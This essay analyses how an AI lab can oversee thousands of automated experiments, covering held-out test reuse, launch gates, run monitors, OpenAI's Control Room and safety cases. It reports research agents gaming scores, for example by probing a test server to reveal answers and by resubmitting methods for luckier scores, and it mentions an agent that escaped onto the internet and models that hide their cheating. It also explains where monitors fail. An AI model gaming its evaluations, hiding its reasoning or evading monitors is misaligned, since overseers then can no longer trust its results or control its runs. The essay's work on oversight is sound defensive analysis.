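The simplest remedy is to give the winner a fresh test. In the safety example, about four of the 200 unsafe variants pass the first test. Giving only those four a second, independent test with the same error rate cuts the chance that any unsafe variant gets through from 98 percent to under 8 percent. In the capability example, a fresh set of 500 questions brings the winner's expected score back to 90 percent.

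Testing each winner on new questions means writing a lot of them. If the invented lab's ten researchers each finish one search a day, they need 5,000 new questions daily. If a winner does badly, they may also be tempted to try the runner-up on the same questions, which would make the second test part of the search.

A lab can save money with a *held-out test*, which it keeps out of the search so that variants cannot be selected or tuned to pass it. This works only if the lab uses the test rarely. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each had 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. Their simulated analyst used the held-out examples only to check which features looked promising. It kept features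 that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a prediction rule. The rule was more than 63 percent accurate on the held-out examples but right only half the time on new data.

Another option is to correct for the number of comparisons. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the problem with a cartoon in which scientists test many colours of jelly bean until one appears to be linked to acne. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. At an error rate of 5 percent, the invented lab could conclude that a single variant's true pass rate is above 90 percent if it scored above 92.2 percent. The best of 200 variants would need to score above 94.7 percent. A variant whose true pass rate is 93 percent would exceed the lower threshold about three quarters of the time but the higher one only 7 percent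 of the time, so the corrected test would miss most improvements of that size. That is a serious drawback in capability research but may be acceptable in safety tests. Dwork and colleagues also note that this kind of correction does not apply when each new hypothesis depends on earlier results, as it normally does in an automated pipeline.

Their own solution is a *reusable holdout*, in which software called Thresholdout controls access to the held-out data. When a researcher submits a variant, the software compares its average scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the researcher learns only that they roughly agree. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether. In the coin-flip experiment, with a threshold of four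 points, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50 percent. In a second experiment, where 20 of the features carried information, the analyst still found a good rule.

With n held-out examples, the mathematical guarantee lets the software answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as fewer than roughly n² answers reveal overfitting. But the constants are large. To guarantee accuracy within four points for 200 variants, with a 5 percent chance of error and the smallest possible budget, the simpler of the proof's two formulas requires about nine million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use. A lab with 500 safety questions could still give out less information per test, but it should not expect the guarantee. Neither this method nor a fresh test helps much if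 the test measures the wrong thing.

### Agents that searched for a better score

Anthropic has published two studies of agents that searched for better training methods, and their results differed greatly outside the original test. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

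The measure is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent with correct training labels, a method that gets the strong model to 70 percent recovers half the gap. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, and recovered 97 percent. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

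The agents did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and receive a score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The 97 percent is therefore the best of many attempts on a test whose scores the agents used to guide their search.

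Some agents also gamed the score. One tried many random starting points, used the luckiest model to train the next generation, and repeated this. Others took the five examples they were least sure of, changed one prediction at a time, and resubmitted to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answers. On mathematics problems, an agent found that the most common answer was often correct and ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, or grouped the solutions by which model had written them. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed them only when the limit was extreme, around ten over hundreds of hours. A tool like Thresholdout would make it harder to find answers by changing one prediction, because a single change moves the score by much less than the noise.

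Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, says the team detected and disqualified these entries. The best method also did well on tasks outside the search, recovering 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, so its high score was not mainly luck. The second method the team tried recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers retuned the settings for each new task, so both methods again benefited somewhat from selection.

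Neither success carried over to a production-scale model. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The summary describes the method tested as the agents' "most effective method", but the one described in the technical report had recovered 78 percent of the gap, and at least one other had recovered 93 percent. Nobody seems to have tried the 97 percent method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the test failed because they did not extract good enough judgements from the larger model, and they tried only one simple way of extracting them. This single failure is only weak evidence that the ideas cannot transfer, though the 97 percent result does not show that they do.

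### Ten alignment failures

In the second study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent wrote a short paper on its proposed method, a monitor checked the code, and a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) was then trained with the method for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

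The best methods closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in almost all tests with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios and another grades the behaviour, so the results reflect any biases the grader has.

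The researchers used the held-out benchmark again to choose which leading method to test with Petri and on the larger models. They acknowledge that it served as a validation set for that choice, so the Petri results are the cleaner evidence. They also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents beat the researchers' ideas on all seven failures that people worked on. The people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so, as Chen and colleagues note, biased upwards.

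Agents tried to exploit this bias. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the study reports came from a cheating attempt.

Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These drops went unflagged in the study's capability check because, with only 200 questions, it could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary is therefore too generous in saying that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities.

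A search for high safety scores can also favor models that refuse too much. When agents worked on a 32-billion-parameter model, their highest-scoring version closed 48 percent of the gap on a combined measure of ten dangers. But it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did, so a check that the researchers had set up in advance rejected it. The best version that passed every check closed 21.6 percent. Without that check, the search would have chosen the higher-scoring version, which looked safer partly because it was less willing to help.

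### Why did the second set of gains hold up better?

The results differ partly because the second study set a lower bar. Its methods had to beat a model not treated for the problem, and the largest model in its transfer tests had 14 billion parameters, while the April method failed on a production model. April's best method also did well on other tasks for small models, so the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest.

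The later study's scoring was also harder to game. In April the agents submitted predictions, and each score could reveal something about individual answers. In the later study they submitted a trained model and never saw a test question. They also had to improve several benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root, so a method that improved all but one benchmark still scored zero.

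The best-supported explanation is that a variant can improve on the benchmark used to develop it without improving on others. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by checking winning variants on several benchmarks. They had agents reduce prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads) using a single benchmark. The winner closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 2 percent on a second, and it made a third worse. It also closed 69 percent on the study's held-out benchmark, so a lab that relied on that test alone would have approved it. In a larger experiment on disguised harmful requests, three teams each worked on a different benchmark. All three improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but their winners showed almost no average change on the benchmarks they had not seen.

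Using several benchmarks still does not make the top of a leaderboard trustworthy. Chen and colleagues used Petri to test for deception in models trained with four methods, from the bottom of the ranking to the top. On a scale where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The middle methods had already achieved most of the improvement that the audits measured. Selection on noise would produce this pattern, but so would a limit on how safe such small models can become. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

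The studies also differ in the agents they used and the problems they set, and nobody has varied these separately. In the second study, the experiment closest to April's production test had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early checkpoint of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. That is much more encouraging than half a point on Sonnet 4, but the search and the final comparison both relied on Petri, so the 65 percent is again the best of many scores on the measure that guided the search. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

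## Can software decide which experiments go ahead?

The invented lab can review 40 of its 1,000 daily runs. Software has to decide on most of the other 960 and pass the doubtful ones to people, or those runs will either wait for months or go ahead unchecked. It can do this at three gates: before a run starts, while it is running, and before anyone builds on its weights or results. Before the run starts, the software can prevent any harm but has only a plan to judge. By the end it has much more evidence, but any harm done during the run has already happened.

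### Before a run starts

A launch gate is most reliable when it uses facts that a scheduler can check without judgement, such as the number of chips a run needs or whether its machines can reach the internet. The invented lab could use this rule:

| | Approve automatically | Send to a person | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Up to 1,000 chips | More than 1,000 chips | More than the project's whole budget |
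| Data | Datasets on an approved list | A new dataset | Held-out safety tests as training data |
| Network | No connection | Named internal services | The open internet |
| Model | Tested, below the lab's danger threshold | Tested, above the threshold | Untested, with tools, outside a sealed test environment |
| Reversibility | Staff can delete everything the run writes | The run changes shared code or data | The run can change its own monitor or logs |

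Each run gets the strictest answer from any row. Adding up points across the rows would let a run make up for having internet access by being small, even though an agent doesn't need many chips to break into a computer system. If a run is refused, the researcher can cut its internet connection or have the model tested, then submit it again.

The row about the model is the hardest to fill in. OpenAI, for example, underestimated the model behind the July break-in. The rule therefore treats an untested model as dangerous, so nobody has to guess. But the break-in happened during a test, so testing also needs a sealed environment and a person's approval.

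OpenAI sorts its own work along similar lines. Right after the break-in, it stopped frontier models from producing output in its research clusters if a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. By 18 August, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work with Astra, with its cyber models or on cyber-related tasks, and many workloads had yet to move to the new environments. By November, the company was training its models without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞. A flat ban like this blocks some harmless work, but it doesn't depend on anyone rating a run correctly.

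Checking datasets against an approved list is not enough, because a dataset's name may not reveal its flaws. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on OpenAI's September guidelines, describes checks by both software and people, including agents that find and repair training tasks in which a model could score well by cheating.

The invented lab's rule would still approve the penalty on long reasoning. The run uses few chips, familiar tasks and a tested model, has no network connection, and produces results that staff can delete. The possible harm is in the thirty lines of code, which might teach the model to stop writing down its intention to cheat. The lab could add a row requiring a person to review every change to a grader. People could keep up with those reviews at about ten new ideas a day, at least until agents start rewriting graders by themselves. Without human review, the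 lab would need another way to check the code itself.

Anthropic's automated Claude reviewer already does this, looking for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Anthropic ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. That is better than it sounds, because the existing checks had missed all of these bugs. But the figure does not account for false alarms, and a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug. Website failures also leave an obvious record to test a reviewer against, whereas nobody has a comparable list of changes that made a model slightly harder to monitor.

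### While it is running

A monitor can examine what a model actually does, which isn't recorded on any launch form. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's small detectors as being followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, all before people respond.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Since 7 August, it has also required the monitoring for all use of Astra with tools. Before July, the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning.

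A lab might want to leave some runs out because monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. The percentage refers to inference, the computing that a model uses to produce output. If the invented lab spends half its computing on inference and half on adjusting weights, monitoring all the inference adds 10 percent to its total computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for the company. Still, a lab that doubles its runs can double its monitoring by buying more chips, which is much easier than finding eight more good reviewers.

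An alert is useful only if something can stop the run. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a central system that can do this. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system as connected to every research workload in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is working on making the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone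 switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on Control Room. Engineers call this failing closed. One fault can halt much harmless research, but a broken control cannot go unnoticed for long. This protection covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the run on 20 September should have stopped automatically after the alert, but staff had to end it by hand. This took two and a half hours, more than 250 times Control Room's 35 seconds. The comparison favours Control Room, because its 35 seconds exclude the time a person or monitor takes to decide to stop the job.

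Eight days after the incident, OpenAI published guidelines under which a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. 卜 reports that the company was still putting them into practice. The rule is sensible, but it would not have helped in September, when somebody quickly acknowledged the alert. A time limit on the decision would have helped more. OpenAI already had one, the 30-minute limit it announced in August. If the September alert was serious enough to fall under that policy, staff exceeded the limit by two hours.

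The invented lab could make the pause automatic, so that a run with an open alert stops after 30 minutes unless a named person clears it. This matters most at night, when none of the eight reviewers is at work. If the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 percent of good runs and each of those loses a whole day, the lab wastes only about 1 percent of its computing, far less than it spends on the monitor. A false alarm would waste much more on a run that occupies thousands of chips. Staff will be tempted to exempt such a run, but it would be better to pay someone to be on call for it.

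### How many alerts can 40 decisions cover?

A run is bad if a reviewer who studied it closely would have stopped it. Suppose that 1 percent of the invented lab's runs are bad, and that the monitor flags 95 percent of the bad runs and 1 percent of the good ones. Of the lab's 1,000 daily runs, 10 are bad and 990 are good. On average, the monitor flags 9.5 of the bad runs and 9.9 of the good ones, for a total of 19.4 alerts, or 1.94 percent of runs. About half of the alerts are for bad runs, and the monitor misses one bad run every two days.

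At that rate, reviewers who make 40 decisions a day can cover about 2,060 runs (40 / 0.0194). That is roughly fifty times as many as they could review one by one, which is the best argument for automated gates. The lab should stay well below this limit, because the queue grows quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. At 1,000 runs a day, reviewers would be busy about half the time, and on the earlier queueing assumptions, one would be free immediately for about 95 percent of the alerts that arrive in working hours.

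The lab could add a second monitor that checks only the first monitor's alerts and sends a person the ones it also flags. Suppose it flags 90 percent of the bad runs it checks and 10 percent of the good ones, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. Of every 1,000 runs, 8.55 bad ones and 0.99 good ones would then reach a person. Alternatively, the lab could use both monitors on every run and send a run to a person if either flags it.

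| Arrangement | Runs that reach a person | Bad runs missed | Runs a day that 40 decisions can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1.94% | 5% | About 2,060 |
| Both monitors must object | 0.95% | 14.5% | About 4,190 |
| Either monitor may object | 11.8% | 0.5% | About 340 |

When both monitors must flag a run, reviewers waste much less time, since nine out of ten alerts are real. But the lab misses almost three times as large a share of its bad runs as with a single monitor. At 4,190 runs a day, it misses about six bad runs daily, compared with one a day for a single monitor at its own limit.

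Better monitors cannot raise the limit much more. If 1 percent of runs are bad, 4,000 runs contain 40 bad ones, so even a perfect monitor would flag enough runs to fill the reviewers' day. The pair gets past 4,000 only because it misses some of the bad runs. A lab that wants to run 10,000 experiments a day has to make bad runs rarer or let software stop some of them permanently without human review.

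The results also depend on numbers the lab doesn't know, such as the share of runs that are bad. If one run in 1,000 is bad, the single monitor raises about 11 alerts per 1,000 runs, and only about one alert in twelve is real. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in most alerts will probably check the real ones less carefully. If one run in ten is bad, 40 decisions cover only about 385 runs.

Assuming that the two monitors make mistakes independently is even more generous. Suppose the second monitor is a copy of the same model with a slightly different prompt, and it wrongly confirms half of the false alarms instead of a tenth. The limit falls from 4,190 runs to about 2,960. If it always agrees with the first monitor, the lab is paying for a second monitor that doesn't change the results.

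A gate also has to keep a record of the runs it refused. If an agent makes small changes to a bad run and submits it again, the single monitor has another 5 percent chance of missing it. Over ten attempts with independent results, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40 percent. The lab should therefore count resubmissions of a run as one request, and send the run to a person after the second or third try.

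Real monitors can raise far fewer alerts than the invented one. IT Brief Australia reports that a system for OpenAI's internal coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 raised moderate alerts, many of them set off deliberately inside the company, and no real session reached the highest alert level. That is about seven moderate alerts a day, which one or two of the invented lab's reviewers could handle. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have produced 100,000 alerts from ten million sessions. So that rate looks pessimistic for a monitor of this kind, at least if the lab sets its threshold as high. But a low count is equally consistent with well-behaved agents and with a monitor that misses most of the trouble.

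### Before anyone builds on the result

The third gate deals with the 96 experiments that can build on one result during a two-day review. Software can label each saved model and finding as provisional until someone clears it, and apply the same label to later runs that use it. The invented lab might allow agents to use provisional results in small experiments, but keep those results out of shared code and any run with more than 1,000 chips. If a reviewer then rejects the penalty on long reasoning, the software can list every variant that descends from it. In population-based training, a model may have many ancestors, and a single provisional ancestor makes the model provisional.

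Before referring a decision to a person, the gate can check that the logs are complete, that no alert is open, and that the winner has done well on a fresh test. The accuracy of the family tree depends on the records behind it. 卜 reports that OpenAI's September guidelines call for unalterable records of what agents did in training, evaluation and internal deployment, mainly so that staff can investigate incidents afterwards.

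Labels work well for files of weights but rather badly for ideas, because an agent can use what it learned from a provisional run in a new run that has no formal connection to the old one. This hardly matters if the agent learned that a lower learning rate helps, but it matters more if the agent learned a trick that raises scores without improving the model.

Human review takes the least effort at this gate, because few results are worth building on. But all three gates share the same 40 decisions a day. Suppose the invented lab reviews ten new ideas a day before launch and ten winning variants before reuse. With the 19.4 alerts from a single monitor, that makes 39.4 decisions. This is just within the limit, but the average wait would be nearly two days. Requiring both monitors to object cuts the total to 29.5 decisions and the wait to less than a quarter of a day, but the lab misses about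 one more bad run every day. Whether that is a good trade isn't a purely technical question, and the answer depends a lot on how bad the bad runs are.

### Can AI models judge AI research?

Apart from the launch table, most of these controls rely on an AI model to detect problems. The alert calculation leaves out several ways the model could be wrong.

If the verdicts of software that approves experiments feed back into a model's training, the model may learn to satisfy that software even where the developers want something else. In reinforcement learning runs on its most capable models, OpenAI works to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders or oversight. Its September guidelines also call for tracking whether a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour in response, according to 卜. These precautions do not establish how common such behaviour is.

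A lab can keep the gate's decisions out of the training score, which reduces the pressure to pass the gate but doesn't remove it. A search that discards every variant the gate rejects still favours variants that happen to pass.

The arithmetic also assumes that a steady 1 percent of runs are bad, but bad runs can come in groups. Agents that work in parallel may share findings and code, as the copies of Claude did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, so if one agent cheats, the others can easily copy it.

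Suppose 50 of the invented lab's agents each work on one run and share their notes, and one agent's cheat gets past the gate. If 22 of the others copy it, the lab has 22 more bad runs that day. A monitor that catches 95 percent of them adds 21 alerts to the usual 19, which is all the reviewers can handle. Reviewers would soon notice that the alerts have a common cause, so the extra work is a smaller problem than a monitor that doesn't recognise the cheat, which would probably miss all 22 runs. A lab would also be wise to keep its reviewing agents from reading one another's verdicts before giving their own, because one mistaken approval could lead to others.

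An AI judge may also not be good enough at judging research. Anthropic writes that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The company tested a related skill on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. Claude proposed a next step based only on the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and its best of April 2026 won 64 percent.

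The trend is encouraging, but 64 percent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the person's choice left room for improvement. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions like its own. Code review at Anthropic raises the same concern, since Claude reviews code that is mostly Claude's. But checking code for known kinds of defect is a narrower job than judging research, so a model may do it well and still fail to notice that a test measured the wrong thing.

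Developers address these problems by not depending on any one judge. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and discusses where each falls short. For the invented lab, a useful combination would be the launch table, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and a reviewer from a different model family. The table is useful because a model can't change the result by appealing to a judge's preferences, since the result depends on whether a run needs more than 1,000 chips.

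A lab can use a fixed test to measure how well a monitor works. It plants 100 runs that it knows to be bad and counts how many the monitor flags. If the monitor's true detection rate is 95 percent, the count will usually be within about two of 95. OpenAI similarly tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. But planted runs can only contain problems that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began limited use of a model trained for very long tasks, it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sessions before it restored limited use.

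People can look for unknown problems by reading a random sample of the runs that raised no alert, but few of those runs are bad. At 1,000 runs a day, the single monitor leaves about 980 unflagged, including an average of one bad run every two days. A reviewer who checked five unflagged runs a day would find a bad one about once in 400 days. If the monitor were much worse than the lab believed and missed half of the bad runs, finding one would still take about 40 days. Random sampling is therefore a slow way to estimate a low miss rate, though it can reveal a kind of problem the monitor wasn't built to detect. Sampling the runs that matter most, such as winners and runs with capable models, is more efficient.

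The risk of using an AI judge depends heavily on what it has the power to do. If it can only pause a run or call a person, its mistakes waste computing and reviewers' time, and a model that has learned to get runs past it still gets only what the launch table allows. An AI judge that can clear a run is much riskier. The second monitor in the arithmetic above has this power, because it dismisses alerts before anyone reads them. If the lab needs such a judge, it should choose the one that differs most from the first monitor and draw most of its samples for human review from the alerts that judge dismissed. There would be about ten of these a day, and on average one would come from a bad run, so a reviewer who checked five a day would find a bad run roughly every two days.

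### How securities trading does it

Stock markets faced a similar problem. Trading software sends orders far faster than people can approve them, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. Under the rule, a broker with access to an exchange must use software that checks orders before they reach the market and blocks any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must keep control of these checks and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. People set the limits and the software applies them, much as in the invented lab's launch table.

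The rule had applied for about a year when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. On that server, the new orders set off an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. While processing 212 customer orders, the software made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

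Several of the failures would be familiar to an AI lab. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally did not read them. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. Staff then made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

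The losses were about $10 million a minute. A stop like Control Room's would have limited further losses after the decision to about $6 million, while taking 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm would have allowed about $300 million. A fixed 30-minute window is therefore reasonable for a run slowly learning a bad behavior, but much too long for an agent breaking into another company's systems. For the second kind of alert, the invented lab should pause the run first and investigate afterwards.

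Trading firms have a big advantage over AI developers because they can measure most of what they fear in dollars, almost immediately. A lab can set equally firm limits on chips, network connections and access to shared code, but it has no such number for how far a model has learned to deceive its graders.

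## Can one safety case cover many models?

A safety case is a lab's written explanation of why it considers a model safe enough, which other people can check for flaws. A lab can write one even if it cannot measure how far the model has learned to deceive. Writing and reviewing a safety case properly takes days or weeks, so the invented lab could not produce 1,000 a day. Safety cases can help with its experiments only if each one covers many models.

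### What goes into a safety case

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, worked out what one might look like for an advanced AI model. Their sample case concerns a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. It has four parts:

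- The *objective* is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- The *argument* is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective. The main claim is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, and the claims below it say that particular abilities fall short of a danger line.
- The *evidence* includes test reports, expert advice on where to draw the lines, and the results of attacks by outside testers.
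- The *scope* describes the model, who can use it, and the assumptions under which the argument holds.

A safety case needs an argument as well as clean test results. For example, someone has to explain why a model that fails to hack a test system could not hack anything important. Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases improve safety, although most practitioners consider them effective. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which writing the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise and the result is a rubber stamp. The invented lab would have to watch for this, because people who want to start 1,000 runs have a strong incentive to get one case that covers them all.

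### What happens when the model changes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a safety evaluation tests a fixed object and stays valid only until the next update. A company that updates a product every few months can retest it each time. But the researcher at the invented lab produces 100 variants from one idea, and an agent may have rewritten the grader by evening.

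Aircraft makers can rely on old evidence because they freeze their software after certification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with AI systems, which developers keep changing through fine-tuning, new data and new tools. Any of these changes can invalidate earlier test results. OpenAI encountered this problem in July with its long-running model, because the existing tests had been adequate for models that gave up sooner.

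A change affects some parts of a safety case more than others. If a researcher raises the penalty on long reasoning, the objective stays the same, and so does the evidence that the test machines have no internet connection, but the behavioural test results go out of date. So a case can cover more models if it relies more on what the models have in common.

### Stretching a case

A lab could write one safety case for a pre-approved range of models, arguing that every model within certain limits is safe enough and using software to check that each run stays inside them. Buhl and colleagues' sample case includes a simple version of this. It allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and for further training that uses roughly 10 percent as much computing as the original training. If the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to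 write a new case.

The other option is a *dynamic safety case*, which the developer links to live measurements and reopens when one crosses a limit. Cârlan and colleagues proposed this for frontier AI in 2024. As Lee and colleagues describe the proposal, the developer writes parts of the argument in a form that software can check and attaches "Safety Performance Indicators" to the claims. For example, the indicator for a claim that few attacks get past the safeguards might be the measured success rate of attacks. If that rate rises above the limit, the claim no longer has support, and people revise the case with help from software.

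*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) also describes a case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that an auditor's assurance should lapse after a set time or drop automatically when something important changes, and that fast-changing parts of a system should get continuous automated checks. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), calls the general practice continuous recertification. One of its examples is SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. The monitor checks an assumption of the case while the system is running, which is more useful than stating in a document that the assumption holds.

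The two options work well together, because a range limits a run's inputs and live measurements can catch unexpected results. But automation makes a case easier to neglect. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a good case is adapted to its context. A dashboard with every indicator green can also become paper safety if nobody checks whether the indicators still measure the right things.

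### A case for one family of runs

Suppose the researcher wants to keep searching for the best penalty for a month, with about 1,000 runs in all. Her top claim is that every model these runs produce is safe enough for the lab's own researchers to test in a sealed environment during the next 30 days. It says nothing about wider use. The claim depends on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Automatic check | If the check fails |
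|---|---|---|
| Every run starts from the coding model that reviewers assessed | Software compares a digital fingerprint of the weights with the one in the case | The run does not start |
| Runs differ only in penalty, learning rate and random starting point, and last at most 500 steps | Software compares code, data and settings with the approved ones | The run needs its own review |
| The trained model still writes down its intention when it cheats | Software tempts the model until it has cheated 200 times and counts how often it wrote down the plan; the limit is 70 percent, against 80 percent for the starting model | Software locks the model and reopens the case |
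| The sealed environment can hold every model in the family | Each trained model takes a hacking test, and software regularly tries to reach the internet from inside | All runs in the family stop |

The third check needs an extra rule. If the software finds no cheating in 200 runs, a person should look, because the model has either stopped cheating or learned to do it in ways the software can't detect.

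Some events void the whole case even if every run passes its checks. Somebody may find a way out of the sealed environment, or discover that the 200 cheating opportunities had leaked into the training data. The starting model may turn out to have a dangerous ability that its assessment missed. The case also expires after 30 days. After any of these events, nobody can start new runs or use the existing models until reviewers approve a revised case. Software can enforce the expiry date, but enforcing the other conditions depends on somebody reporting the problem.

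The 70 percent limit is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. A variant exactly as open about cheating as the starting model falls below the limit by chance in about one in 3,400 tests. Over 1,000 runs, that gives about a one in four chance of reopening the case needlessly, which is tolerable. A variant that writes down its plan only 65 percent of the time still passes about 8 percent of the time. Raising the limit to 75 percent would catch nearly all of those variants, but good ones would fail almost every day.

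The choice of model the software uses for comparison also matters. Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for claiming that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", partly by arguing that its safety scores show no significant decline compared with the previous version or some alternative system. Comparing with the previous version is the risky choice. Suppose agents at the invented lab build each variant on the last, and each is open about cheating one percentage point less often than its parent. After 20 generations, the rate has fallen from 80 to 60 percent, but there is a better than even chance that no single comparison showed a drop of ten points. A comparison with the original model would detect the decline almost every time.

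The fourth assumption supports most of the claim. If a machine has no connection to the outside, no model on it can send data out, whatever its penalty or learning rate. Lee and colleagues class arguments of this kind as deductive. These arguments work equally well for one model or 1,000, but they fail if the premise is false, as it was in OpenAI's July break-in. The check therefore includes a hacking test, but the lab has only established that the environment can hold models up to a certain level of skill.

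Feakins and colleagues would probably have a more basic objection. They criticise proposals to give pretraining a separate safety case, because the stages of development affect one another and a system needs to be assessed as a whole. The researcher's case has the same weakness, since it assumes that the assessment of the starting model is sound. If earlier training had taught that model to hide some of its cheating, all 1,000 variants could inherit the habit and match the 80 percent baseline. The lab can reduce the problem by including the starting model's safety case in the evidence for the family, so that withdrawing that case also voids the family's, but it still needs people who understand how the stages affect one another.

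### Small changes with large effects

Pre-approving a range of settings assumes that similar settings produce similarly safe models. There is now a good deal of evidence against relying on this assumption.

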